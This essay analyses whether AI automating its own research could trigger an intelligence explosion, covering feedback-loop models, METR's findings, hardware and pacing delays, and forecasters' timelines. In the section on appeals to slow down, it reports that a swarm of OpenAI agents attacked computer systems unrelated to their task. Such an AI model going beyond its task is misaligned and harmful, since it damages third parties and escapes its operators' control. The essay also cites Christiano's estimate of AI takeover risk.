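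Suppose there are only two fields, software and chip design. In this invented example, 1% better software speeds up software discoveries by 0.8% and chip-design discoveries by 0.3%, while 1% better chips speed up chip-design discoveries by 0.8% and software discoveries by 0.3%. Neither field can sustain an acceleration alone, since 0.8 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, discoveries in each come 1.1% faster, which is enough for the growth rate to rise. In a larger network of fields, the number to compare with 1 is the dominant eigenvalue of the table of effects, which measures how strongly the network amplifies its own progress.

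Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds the same effect among companies. Each company's self-improvement loop might be too weak to sustain itself, but ideas that spread between companies through papers, tools and hiring could push the industry over the threshold. An estimate for one laboratory can therefore be too low for the field. However, loops that pass through chip factories or competitors' products take much longer than loops within one company's software.

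### The time a training run takes

Most models of an intelligence explosion assume that AI progress speeds up further research continuously, without waiting for the next training run. Ord uses "generation time" for the time each round of improvement takes, and shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

Ord illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If artificial researchers double their own speed in two years, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so all the doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, because someone has to train and test a model, the process settles into a steady sixteenfold improvement a year, which is extremely fast but no longer accelerating.

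Some loops are much quicker than training runs. An agent can rewrite its own harness in seconds, while developers need months to improve pretraining and decades to replace the machines that make chips. Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon, because they change only a small part of the system. Eth and Davidson consider another way around long training runs, in which AI systems use some of their efficiency gains to shorten them. A developer whose software has become twice as efficient can train an equally good model in half the time, or a better one in the same time. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum too.

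Burtsev gives a simple upper limit on the speed. If each gain in capability leads to a gain 1.5 times as large one cycle later, the amplification can't exceed 1.5 per cycle, however many researchers or chips a company adds. That is a factor of 3.4 a year with four-month cycles and 130 with one-month cycles. Training times therefore affect how fast an explosion can go more than whether it happens.

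### Cotra's extrapolation

On 6 November 2026, the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Cotra argued that the measured speed-up could compound. Better models should automate more of the work and raise the uplift above her estimate of ten, and still better models would then arrive sooner. If this continues, she writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

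As a rough calculation, suppose AI research now moves at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again with every two years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace. That roughly matches the past year if AI caused the whole speed-up. The next year would then bring about 3.4 years' worth of progress, compared with two if the pace held steady, and the pace would become infinite after about 17 months. For superintelligence to arrive within twelve months, either the compounding must be stronger than this or superintelligence must be no more than about 3.4 years' worth of progress away at the old pace.

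The calculation also shows that we would learn little from the first year, because the difference between 2 and 3.4 years' worth of progress is smaller than the range in METR's estimate of the present pace, which is 1.3 to 3 times the old one.

### Naam's case against an explosion

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued the opposite six weeks earlier in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and is superhuman at some narrow tasks, but estimates that this loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He thinks that real research is much harder than benchmarks, that impressive-looking gains bring sharply diminishing returns, and that companies have needed exponentially more resources to keep up the pace. Better AI may be needed simply to keep progress from slowing. Naam also sees no sign of acceleration,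 though he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

Naam's estimate draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose version of the test applies before AI does all the research. They estimate that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. When *r* is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

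Cunningham and colleagues estimated AI's effect so far by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI had no clearly proven benefit for engineers at the start of that period, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. That is one doubling every 8 points, or about 9% per point. They think even this is too high, because staff probably overestimate their uplift and labour is only part of research effort. But they expect the return per point to keep rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

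### Does METR's report answer Naam?

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled is strong evidence against Naam's claim that nothing was accelerating. But it does not refute his main argument, because Anthropic was hiring and adding chips throughout the year, and a self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without such growth. Burtsev shows that progress can be rapid without self-amplification, and that a loop can cross the threshold before anyone notices the pace changing.

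The later figures allow a rough update of the test. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in April 2026 and about 12 in October. If the index normally rises 15 points a year and Anthropic's version has a similar scale, the company, moving at double the usual pace, gained about 15 points in those six months. With *r* at 1, a self-sustaining loop would have required research effort to grow tenfold over those 15 points, taking the reported uplift from 4 to 40. With *r* at 2.1, the value implied by Ho's best guess, the uplift would have needed to reach only 12, about what the staff reported.

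This agreement is partly luck, and the second calculation overstates the loop's strength by treating labour as the whole of research effort. If labour has only half the weight, the loop was too weak by a factor of about two at *r* = 2.1 and about four at *r* = 1. The factor of four is close to the lower end of Naam's range. So Naam and Cotra disagree mainly about *r* and how well labour can replace compute, for which METR published no estimates, and less about whether AI is making researchers faster.

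Davidson goes through the loop stage by stage and reaches a similar view. He thinks an explosion is more likely than he did before, but that "it could still go either way". Better models now seem to him to add much more research labour than he had expected. He has changed his mind only slightly on whether extra labour can make up for limited compute, because the doubling is evidence only against bottlenecks as severe as those in the last row of the substitution table. It is little evidence against a ceiling of several times today's pace or higher, which he finds more plausible. Mowshowitz emphasises that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but METR wasn't confident about this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

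### A short step or a wait of years

The strength of the loop affects when AI research is fully automated as well as what follows. Suppose that progress is running at twice the old pace when an Automated Coder arrives, and that full automation would take another four years at the old pace. If the speed-up compounds as in the calculation above, the wait is about 13 months. If the pace stays doubled, the wait is two years. If the easy gains run out and the speed-up fades, the wait could be close to four years, or longer if compute also becomes scarce.

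Forecasters have moved towards expecting a faster takeoff. According to a summary in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Davidson's 2023 takeoff model gave a median of 2.9 years (80% interval 0.8 to 12.5 years) between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Lifland and colleagues now expect both the Superhuman AI Researcher and an intelligence explosion in 2027, which would put the two less than a year apart.

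*r* matters even more after full automation. Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model gave about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. If *r* is well below 1, automated researchers would still make rapid progress at first, but reaching superintelligence could then take years and would depend on new chips.

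Even without an intelligence explosion, people might not have much time. Ord points out that if automation made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, each year would still bring as much progress as human researchers make in a decade. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the debate over AI safety should centre on an explosion. He had written earlier, in his introduction to Naam's essay, that the AI of 2040 would look godlike whether or not an explosion happened in 2027.

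## What outside the research itself could cause delay?

Most technical forecasts assume that developers go as fast as they can and can buy whatever they need. Shortages of chips, electricity or money could slow them, and companies or governments could also choose to slow development. On present figures, a moderate hardware shortage would probably delay progress by months. If the slowdown were deliberate, the delay could be anything from a few days to many years, depending mostly on politics.

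### Chips, electricity and memory

The AI computing capacity that the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. That is slower than in 2023, when it grew roughly sixfold as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the success of ChatGPT. Some data suggest a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next chips arrive in quantity.

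Computing capacity has grown faster at the largest data centres than in total. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Electricity has therefore not yet stopped the leading companies from building, although AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to the power use of New York State.

Memory chips are scarcer. The market researcher IDC said in a forecast reported by Android Authority in December 2026 that supply agreements and AI orders already take about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Phone buyers have borne much of the shortage so far because AI companies can outbid them. But if AI accounted for all of the half already taken, its needs grew 2.5-fold a year and memory production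 stayed flat, it would need the world's entire output in about nine months. Production will grow, and new chips may need less memory for the same work, but AI companies can't keep expanding for long by taking memory from phones.

### Money

Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to a June analysis by Epoch AI. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or draw on their savings. In late November, Reuters reported a Bank of England warning that the largest cloud companies would issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one area more likely to spread. It also said share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

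A crash would leave existing chips running but could stop orders for new ones. Neither Epoch AI nor the Bank estimates how many months of delay this risk adds. The risk also overlaps with other reasons for long timelines, because a crash is most likely if AI disappoints investors. If a forecast has already been pushed back because progress may be weak, adding the full delay from a crash caused by weak progress would count some of the same delay twice.

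### How much would slower hardware growth matter?

Effective compute grows through both hardware and software, so a shortage of chips slows only part of it. If training compute grows by a factor *c* each year and software efficiency by a factor *s*, the time needed to reach a given level of effective compute is proportional to

1 / ln(*c* × *s*).

If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the milestone in this example is 24 months away. The table shows how long reaching it would take if hardware growth slows, using both Anson Ho's estimate that software progress is tenfold a year and Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of threefold.

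| Yearly growth in training compute | Wait if software improves tenfold a year | Wait if software improves threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2.5-fold | 27.5 months | 30 months |
| None | 38 months | 54 months |

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) supports the middle column. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms account for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had usually guessed more. The largest models may still have exceeded that figure, since it covers only "most" of them.

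But the table assumes that software progress continues unchanged when chips run short, and researchers need chips for their experiments. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His figures are good evidence that a shortage would not stop the next training run, but much weaker evidence that research would not slow. The true delays would be somewhat longer than the table's.

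### Appeals to slow down

In the debate of autumn 2026, "pacing" means holding back AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Dario Amodei called for it in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

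Anthropic committed to only one of his three steps on its own: giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. These evaluators can check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, but they don't slow development themselves. The other two steps, common limits for companies in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments, depend on others. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, but objects that companies with so much money at stake should not police themselves.

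Later that month Geoffrey Hinton and others, including OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, published a white paper warning that a year's worth of advances could happen in weeks. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that they want governments to have ways to pause or slow automated research. The white paper gives little reason to expect that anyone will use them. It also says an explosion is far from certain, because limited compute, long training runs or diminishing returns could prevent it.

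In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project goes much further and calls for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement, because it thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) makes a more limited proposal. Companies would disclose how they use their chips, auditors would check the disclosures, and from January 2027 no more than 15% of compute could go to capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

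That estimate is plausible. Their example company spends 64% of its compute on such research, so the cap would cut it by a factor of 4.3. If labour and compute have equal weight in research, software progress would slow by about half, and a milestone one year away would take two years. The delay could be longer, because the AI agents that supply much of the labour run on the same chips.

### What companies have changed

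On 30 November, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Because the companies are so close, the delay may hardly change when the first one reaches a milestone. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

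Under another new rule, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that this adds up to a delay of only 84 days over six generations of models. This calculation assumes no progress during each wait. If research with the previous model runs at 80% of the speed the new one would allow, each wait causes a delay of less than three days, and six waits cause a delay of about 17 days.

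In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. Over six generations, the total delay would be 12 to 18 months by Häggström's method, or two and a half to three and a half months if research continued at 80% speed during the waits. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

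Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter, but a company can keep using a model it has not released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, describes three unreleased models at Anthropic. The one from November scores well above Anthropic's best public model.

Anthropic has no obligation to keep these measures. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and the Center for AI Safety criticized that decision in its November statement. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed that companies adopt common limits on pretraining loss and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in this one. Pretraining loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, so a company could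 stay within the limit and still make its models much better at research.

### Governments and courts

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and not legally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In November Trump said he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the United States far behind China, then told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

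Congress could act without him, but it seldom acts quickly, and passing a law can take several years, as Amodei pointed out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). California may be faster. SB 27, a bill introduced there on 8 December, would cap the share of compute that the largest developers spend on frontier research and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, write in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that both rules would take effect in April 2027. The legislature has not yet passed the bill.

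A court could in principle act sooner. On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices. The suit has not halted any work so far.

China's economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards. An essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. These statements make an agreement with the United States easier to imagine, but neither commits China to slowing down.

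Without an agreement, a pause by American companies could delay a milestone only until Chinese developers reached it. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, an American pause would delay the milestone by at most 6 to 12 months, however long the pause lasted. The delay could be longer if Chinese progress depends on copying American models.

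An agreement would also be hard to enforce if advanced models need little computation. Several proposals rely on monitoring large collections of chips. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, fears that Kaplan's figures undermine these proposals, because a group with a smaller, unmonitored cluster could use the same algorithms. A commenter points out in reply that Anthropic's most capable models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, so monitoring could still catch the largest runs.

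### How likely is a long delay?

In the best available estimate, a panel of forecasters at the Swift Centre gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing, voluntary or compulsory, would delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI by a year or more. Oscar, in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, derives a median delay of about four months and a mean of about eight from their answers. Adding these delays to the AI Futures Project's forecasts makes the median dates seven to nine months later.

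Four of the forecasters gave a 25–30% chance that government-mandated pacing would cause at least one month's delay, and four gave 55–70%. Those in the lower group tended to expect AI to advance sooner, which leaves governments less time to act. Estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would extend to two years ranged from 17% to 80%, largely because the forecasters disagreed about how fast China would catch up and whether it would agree to slow down too. They thought a long delay would probably need government action, which an AI-caused catastrophe would make more likely. Some thought that voluntary measures had already guaranteed a month's delay.

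### Adjusting a fastest-path forecast

A forecast may already include some outside delays, so it helps to check before adding more. The full AI Futures Model allows for slower growth in chips, so adding a separate hardware delay would count it twice. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts assume that pacing continues at the level of the recent past, so only further slowing would justify later dates.

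It is better to add a range of delays than a single average. Suppose there is a 45% chance of a one-month delay, a 36% chance of four months and a 19% chance of 32 months. These invented figures reproduce the panel's median, mean and chance of a long delay. Now take a forecast that gives a milestone a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 on the fastest path, 68.5% by the end of November and 64% by the end of August. With a 32-month delay, the milestone would have to be possible by April 2026 to arrive in time, and it was not. The adjusted chance is

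0.45 × 68.5% + 0.36 × 64% + 0.19 × 0%,

or about 54%. The possibility of a long delay accounts for most of the drop from 70%.

This calculation, like Oscar's, assumes that slowing is equally likely whenever the milestone is due. But Oscar expects slowing to be more likely if timelines are longer, because governments would have more time to pass laws. A forecast for the 2030s therefore needs a larger adjustment than the panel's figures suggest, and a forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 needs a smaller one, unless an accident or a court order forces a sudden halt.

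## Why do some forecasters expect a short wait and others a long one?

In *Import AI 455*, a May 2026 newsletter issue, Jack Clark gave a chance of over 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no people involved. In mid-November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cut his forecast from most of a decade to a few years in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Three days later, the safety researcher Paul Christiano gave about a one in three chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year, in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind expects a much longer wait. His median for full automation is 2040, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a late-November debate.

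The table puts these beside other forecasts from 2026.

| Forecaster | Date of statement | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Spring | Full automation of AI research | About 26% by the end of 2028 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Spring | AI research parity | Median early 2031 |
| Ajeya Cotra | Spring | AI research parity | Median early 2030 |
| Jack Clark | 4 May | AI that could build its own successor without people | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
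| Demis Hassabis | October | AGI | Two to three years |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | 13 November | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | A couple of years, possibly a couple of months |
| Dwarkesh Patel | 13 November | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
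| Paul Christiano | 16 November | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | 18 November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 27 November | Full automation of AI research | Slightly above 50% in 2027 |
| Ege Erdil | 27 November | Intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | 27 November | "Full automation" | Median 2040 |

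Parity is the point at which a company would be better off dismissing all its AI researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. It comes before full automation, because the researchers may still be contributing a good deal. Christiano, like Lifland and colleagues, assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, and Greenblatt's figures mostly exclude that possibility. Patel's summary of the debate doesn't specify whether Erdil's date of 2040 refers to all work or only to AI research. If it refers to all work, including plumbing, it is compatible with a much earlier date for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

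The November forecasts are not independent of one another. Nearly all of them followed METR's assessment of Anthropic, and forecasters also read each other. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2026), who was already shortening his forecasts that month, wrote that Christiano's interview had pushed him further. Several people revising their forecasts in the same fortnight is therefore weaker evidence than several separate investigations would be.

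### Most AI research is routine work

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, relied mainly on public papers and products. In his account, AI usually advances when people take a system that works, enlarge some part of it, see what breaks, fix that, and enlarge it again. Ideas as important as the transformer are rare. Clark doesn't think AI can produce such ideas yet, but he thinks it could still improve itself without them, only more slowly.

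His evidence is that test scores have risen quickly. In CORE-Bench, an agent has to reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code, and the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. In another test, Anthropic asks each of its models to speed up the training of a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the training 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

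The least impressive score comes from the test most like a company's own work. In PostTrainBench, an agent receives a small open model and has to train it to do better on a given benchmark. The best agents scored 25–28% in April, compared with 51% for the versions that the models' developers trained.

Clark also gave reasons for doubt. Mathematicians had used a Gemini model on about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős, and it produced 13 solutions, only one of which they considered even mildly interesting. He also noted that no AI system had produced a more impressive insight in the ten years since AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, astonished experts with a single move. The first reason is less convincing now, because OpenAI released its 372 mathematical results only five months later.

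A more lasting objection is that progress in algorithms seems to depend on a few large ideas rather than routine work. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of a decade's measured gain in efficiency to the transformer and one correction to scaling. But Clark's forecast covers less than three years, and the field can easily advance for that long without a large idea. His milestone is also fairly modest, because an AI system that "could plausibly" build its successor need not do it as well as a human team. A company might therefore reach the milestone and still keep its researchers.

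### Mathematics as a preview of AI research

Patel argued for long timelines in 2025 because AI couldn't learn on the job, and he still makes that criticism. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that current models are still worse than people at almost everything, and that a model that can solve a Millennium Prize problem still can't edit his videos. But he now expects automated AI research to produce a system that learns as people do, rather than having to wait for one.

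Patel changed his mind because of AI's results in mathematics. Two years earlier, he had asked Dario Amodei why models that knew so many fields never made discoveries by connecting them. By autumn 2026, models were making hundreds of such discoveries, and OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. In an essay that Patel quotes, Toby Ord objected that there was still very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem without being able to do either.

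He thinks this weakness matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, so settling a thousand obscure conjectures might do little for mathematics. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training recipe works, and it could gain a great deal from testing a thousand small changes to a recipe.

Patel applies this to the transformer, the usual example of an idea that AI could not have had. Several researchers already knew before 2017 that attention, its central mechanism, helped models handle long sequences. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic told him that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a tireless system that had read every paper might have found it. But hindsight makes this look easier than it would have been. Douglas knows which existing ideas belonged together, while a system working in 2015 would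 have had to use computing power to test many combinations that failed.

The most ambitious part of Patel's forecast is what happens after automation. He expects as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which is about six years' worth. Most of the extra progress would have to come from software, because chip production can't grow that fast. If software normally supplies 62% of progress, as Anson Ho's best guess implies, it would have to improve at

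1 + (6 − 1)/0.62,

or about nine times its usual pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic corresponds to about 2.6 times if AI caused the whole doubling. Mathematics gives good reason to think that AI will become skilled at research, but it reveals little about whether that skill can produce a ninefold speed-up on a limited number of chips.

### Superintelligence within a year?

Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center and once led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent learning from human feedback. He recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. In three lectures in November and the interview with Patel, he argued from the feedback loop. He expects the quantity and quality of research labour to rise rapidly as AI takes over more of AI development.

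Christiano thinks a system trained in a data centre could have abilities that would leave people very little chance of competing with it, even if it knew little about the outside world. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. So Christiano's theory of how superintelligence would arrive is old, and recent evidence has mainly changed his estimate of when.

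Christiano's estimate of one chance in three also means he thinks superintelligence probably won't arrive within the year. He sees the matter as urgent because of the stakes. He puts the risk of AI taking over within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and says the top priority is to find out whether such systems are three, six or twelve months away. Someone could accept his case for a pause without expecting superintelligence by the end of 2027.

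### Engineering ahead of judgement

Greenblatt and Clark saw much the same evidence in the same season but reached different forecasts. In early 2026, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%, which is still less than half of Clark's figure.

Several models had exceeded his expectations within a few months. He had also set agents to work on two large programming projects whose results were easy to check, and he judged that they did 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. He then gave agents a hard AI research task, improving something that experts had already optimised well. They made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They had trouble finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

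An agent that makes a bad decision on an easy-to-check project can run the tests, see what went wrong and try again, but it gets far fewer tries when each experiment is expensive. To use scarce chips better than the best human researchers, AI would need research taste at least as good as theirs, which Greenblatt thought was several years away at the current rate. He suspected that taste comes mostly from pretraining or from practice in the particular field, and transfers poorly between fields. Pretraining had been improving at perhaps a third to a half of the overall pace of AI progress.

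If he was right about pretraining, OpenAI's record of faster pretraining progress in 2026 is a reason to expect a shorter wait than he forecast. His figures also predate METR's assessment and most of the year's mathematical results.

Greenblatt points out that subtracting one median date in the table from another can overstate the typical wait between them. His median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI is about three and a half years after his median for parity, but if parity arrives before 2035, he expects a typical wait of only about 1.75 years between the two. One reason is that a long delay in either step pushes back the final date. Suppose each of two steps has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each step is one year, but both are quick only 36% of the time, so the median for the two together is 11 years. Subtracting the medians would give ten years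 for the second step, although it usually takes one. Greenblatt also expects faster progress after parity if parity comes early.

### Erdil's doubts about the loop

Erdil thinks his main disagreement with Kokotajlo and Christiano is about the software intelligence explosion, which might bring ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in it. He puts the chance at 10–20% over the next three years, which Patel summarises as around 20% before 2029.

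He does expect AI itself to improve quickly. He predicts that in 2027 AI systems will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. He also works at a frontier laboratory, so not everyone with long timelines is an outsider who hasn't seen the latest models.

Erdil gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2040. If an explosion would bring full automation with it, that leaves 30 percentage points for the twelve years from 2029 to 2040. If 2028 ends without an explosion, the chance of full automation by 2040 would be 30/80, or 37.5%, and his median should move to after 2040. He expects either a very fast transition soon or quite a slow one, so the median describes neither outcome well.

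Erdil's probabilities are also closer to Kokotajlo's than the dates suggest. At 20%, the top of Erdil's range, the odds are one to four, so evidence four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in any other would bring him to even odds, close to Kokotajlo's view. Both men said the gap was not huge and that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan. Christiano's estimate is further from Erdil's. If Erdil's 10–20% is spread evenly over three years, it comes to between 3.5% and 7% a year, while Christiano gives superintelligence a 33% chance in the first year.

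Kokotajlo replies to Erdil that limits such as poor data efficiency will "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has automated research. This argument holds only if those limits don't prevent the automation itself, and poor data efficiency could delay the AI researchers that are supposed to fix it. If most of the work gives feedback that is quick and easy to get, as Clark and Patel believe, AI could automate research despite poor data efficiency and then solve that problem.

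Other sceptics dispute different parts of the case. Naam argued in September that the loop was far too weak to sustain itself, and Tadepalli doubts that AI has sped up Anthropic's research as much as the AI Futures Project infers. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) is more concerned with what happens outside the laboratory. He thinks people should take recursive self-improvement seriously, but that no milestone reached in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. That claim could be true even if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027.

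### Mowshowitz's position in between

Mowshowitz agrees with much of the case for short timelines but considers a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 slightly less likely than not. If nobody slowed development, he would be surprised, "but not shocked", to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also thinks it is a clear mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 only a negligible chance.

He worries that some people overreacted to METR's report. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal acceleration for months, so he thinks forecasters who made large revisions in November were mostly correcting their earlier failure to listen. If he is right, the size of a forecaster's revision that month is a poor measure of how strong the new evidence was, because someone who had believed the companies all along had much less reason to revise.

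He is also cautious because small differences in the rate of acceleration lead to very large differences in when superintelligence arrives. He therefore asks for plans that would work if it came in 2027 and would not fail if it came later.

### What groups of researchers think

Individual forecasters are not a representative sample of people who work on AI. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether the researchers expected AI to automate AI research and how they thought this would happen.

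Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Participants mentioned limited compute in 11 interviews and limited data in five.

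The agreement is weaker than it sounds because Field and colleagues defined automated research systems broadly, as ones able to "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". The coding agents of late 2026 already meet that definition, so a participant could expect such systems soon and still think full automation was decades away. The study gives no median date for either.

The sample probably leans towards people who take the subject seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, of whom 25 took part, and they found ten of those 25 through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. They also sought out dissenters, but they did not claim to measure the opinion of the field.

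The clearest division was between researchers at frontier companies, who mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvement, and academics, who more often saw major obstacles, some of which would require conceptual breakthroughs. One former company researcher attributed this to people inside the companies having watched one objection after another turn out to be wrong. Academics said that their culture rewards criticism and that they remember decades of broken promises about AI. Sceptics added that companies have investors to impress, and other participants said that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies. The division therefore doesn't show which side is right, because people at the companies know more about the newest models but are also a self-selected group with money at stake.

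Some participants named a milestone that would change their minds, and several chose METR's time horizon. One participant at a frontier company wanted to see a 40-hour horizon, then perhaps five doublings away. AI may already have passed that milestone on METR's kind of task, but by May 2026 the test no longer had enough hard problems to confirm it.

Toner and colleagues found a similar division at their workshop in July 2025, and traced it to four pictures of how automation proceeds:

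- **Explosion.** AI does more and more of the work, and each gain helps to remove the next obstacle. Research becomes 10 times as productive, then 100 times, then 1,000.
- **Fizzle.** AI also does more and more of the work, but the results become too small to drive further gains, and capabilities level off early.
- **Bottleneck.** AI automates some tasks completely and never masters others, such as devising a new research programme. The remaining human work sets the pace.
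- **Expanding pie.** Whenever AI takes over a task, people discover that further progress needs some new contribution that AI can't yet make. Research may speed up greatly, but people remain central to it.

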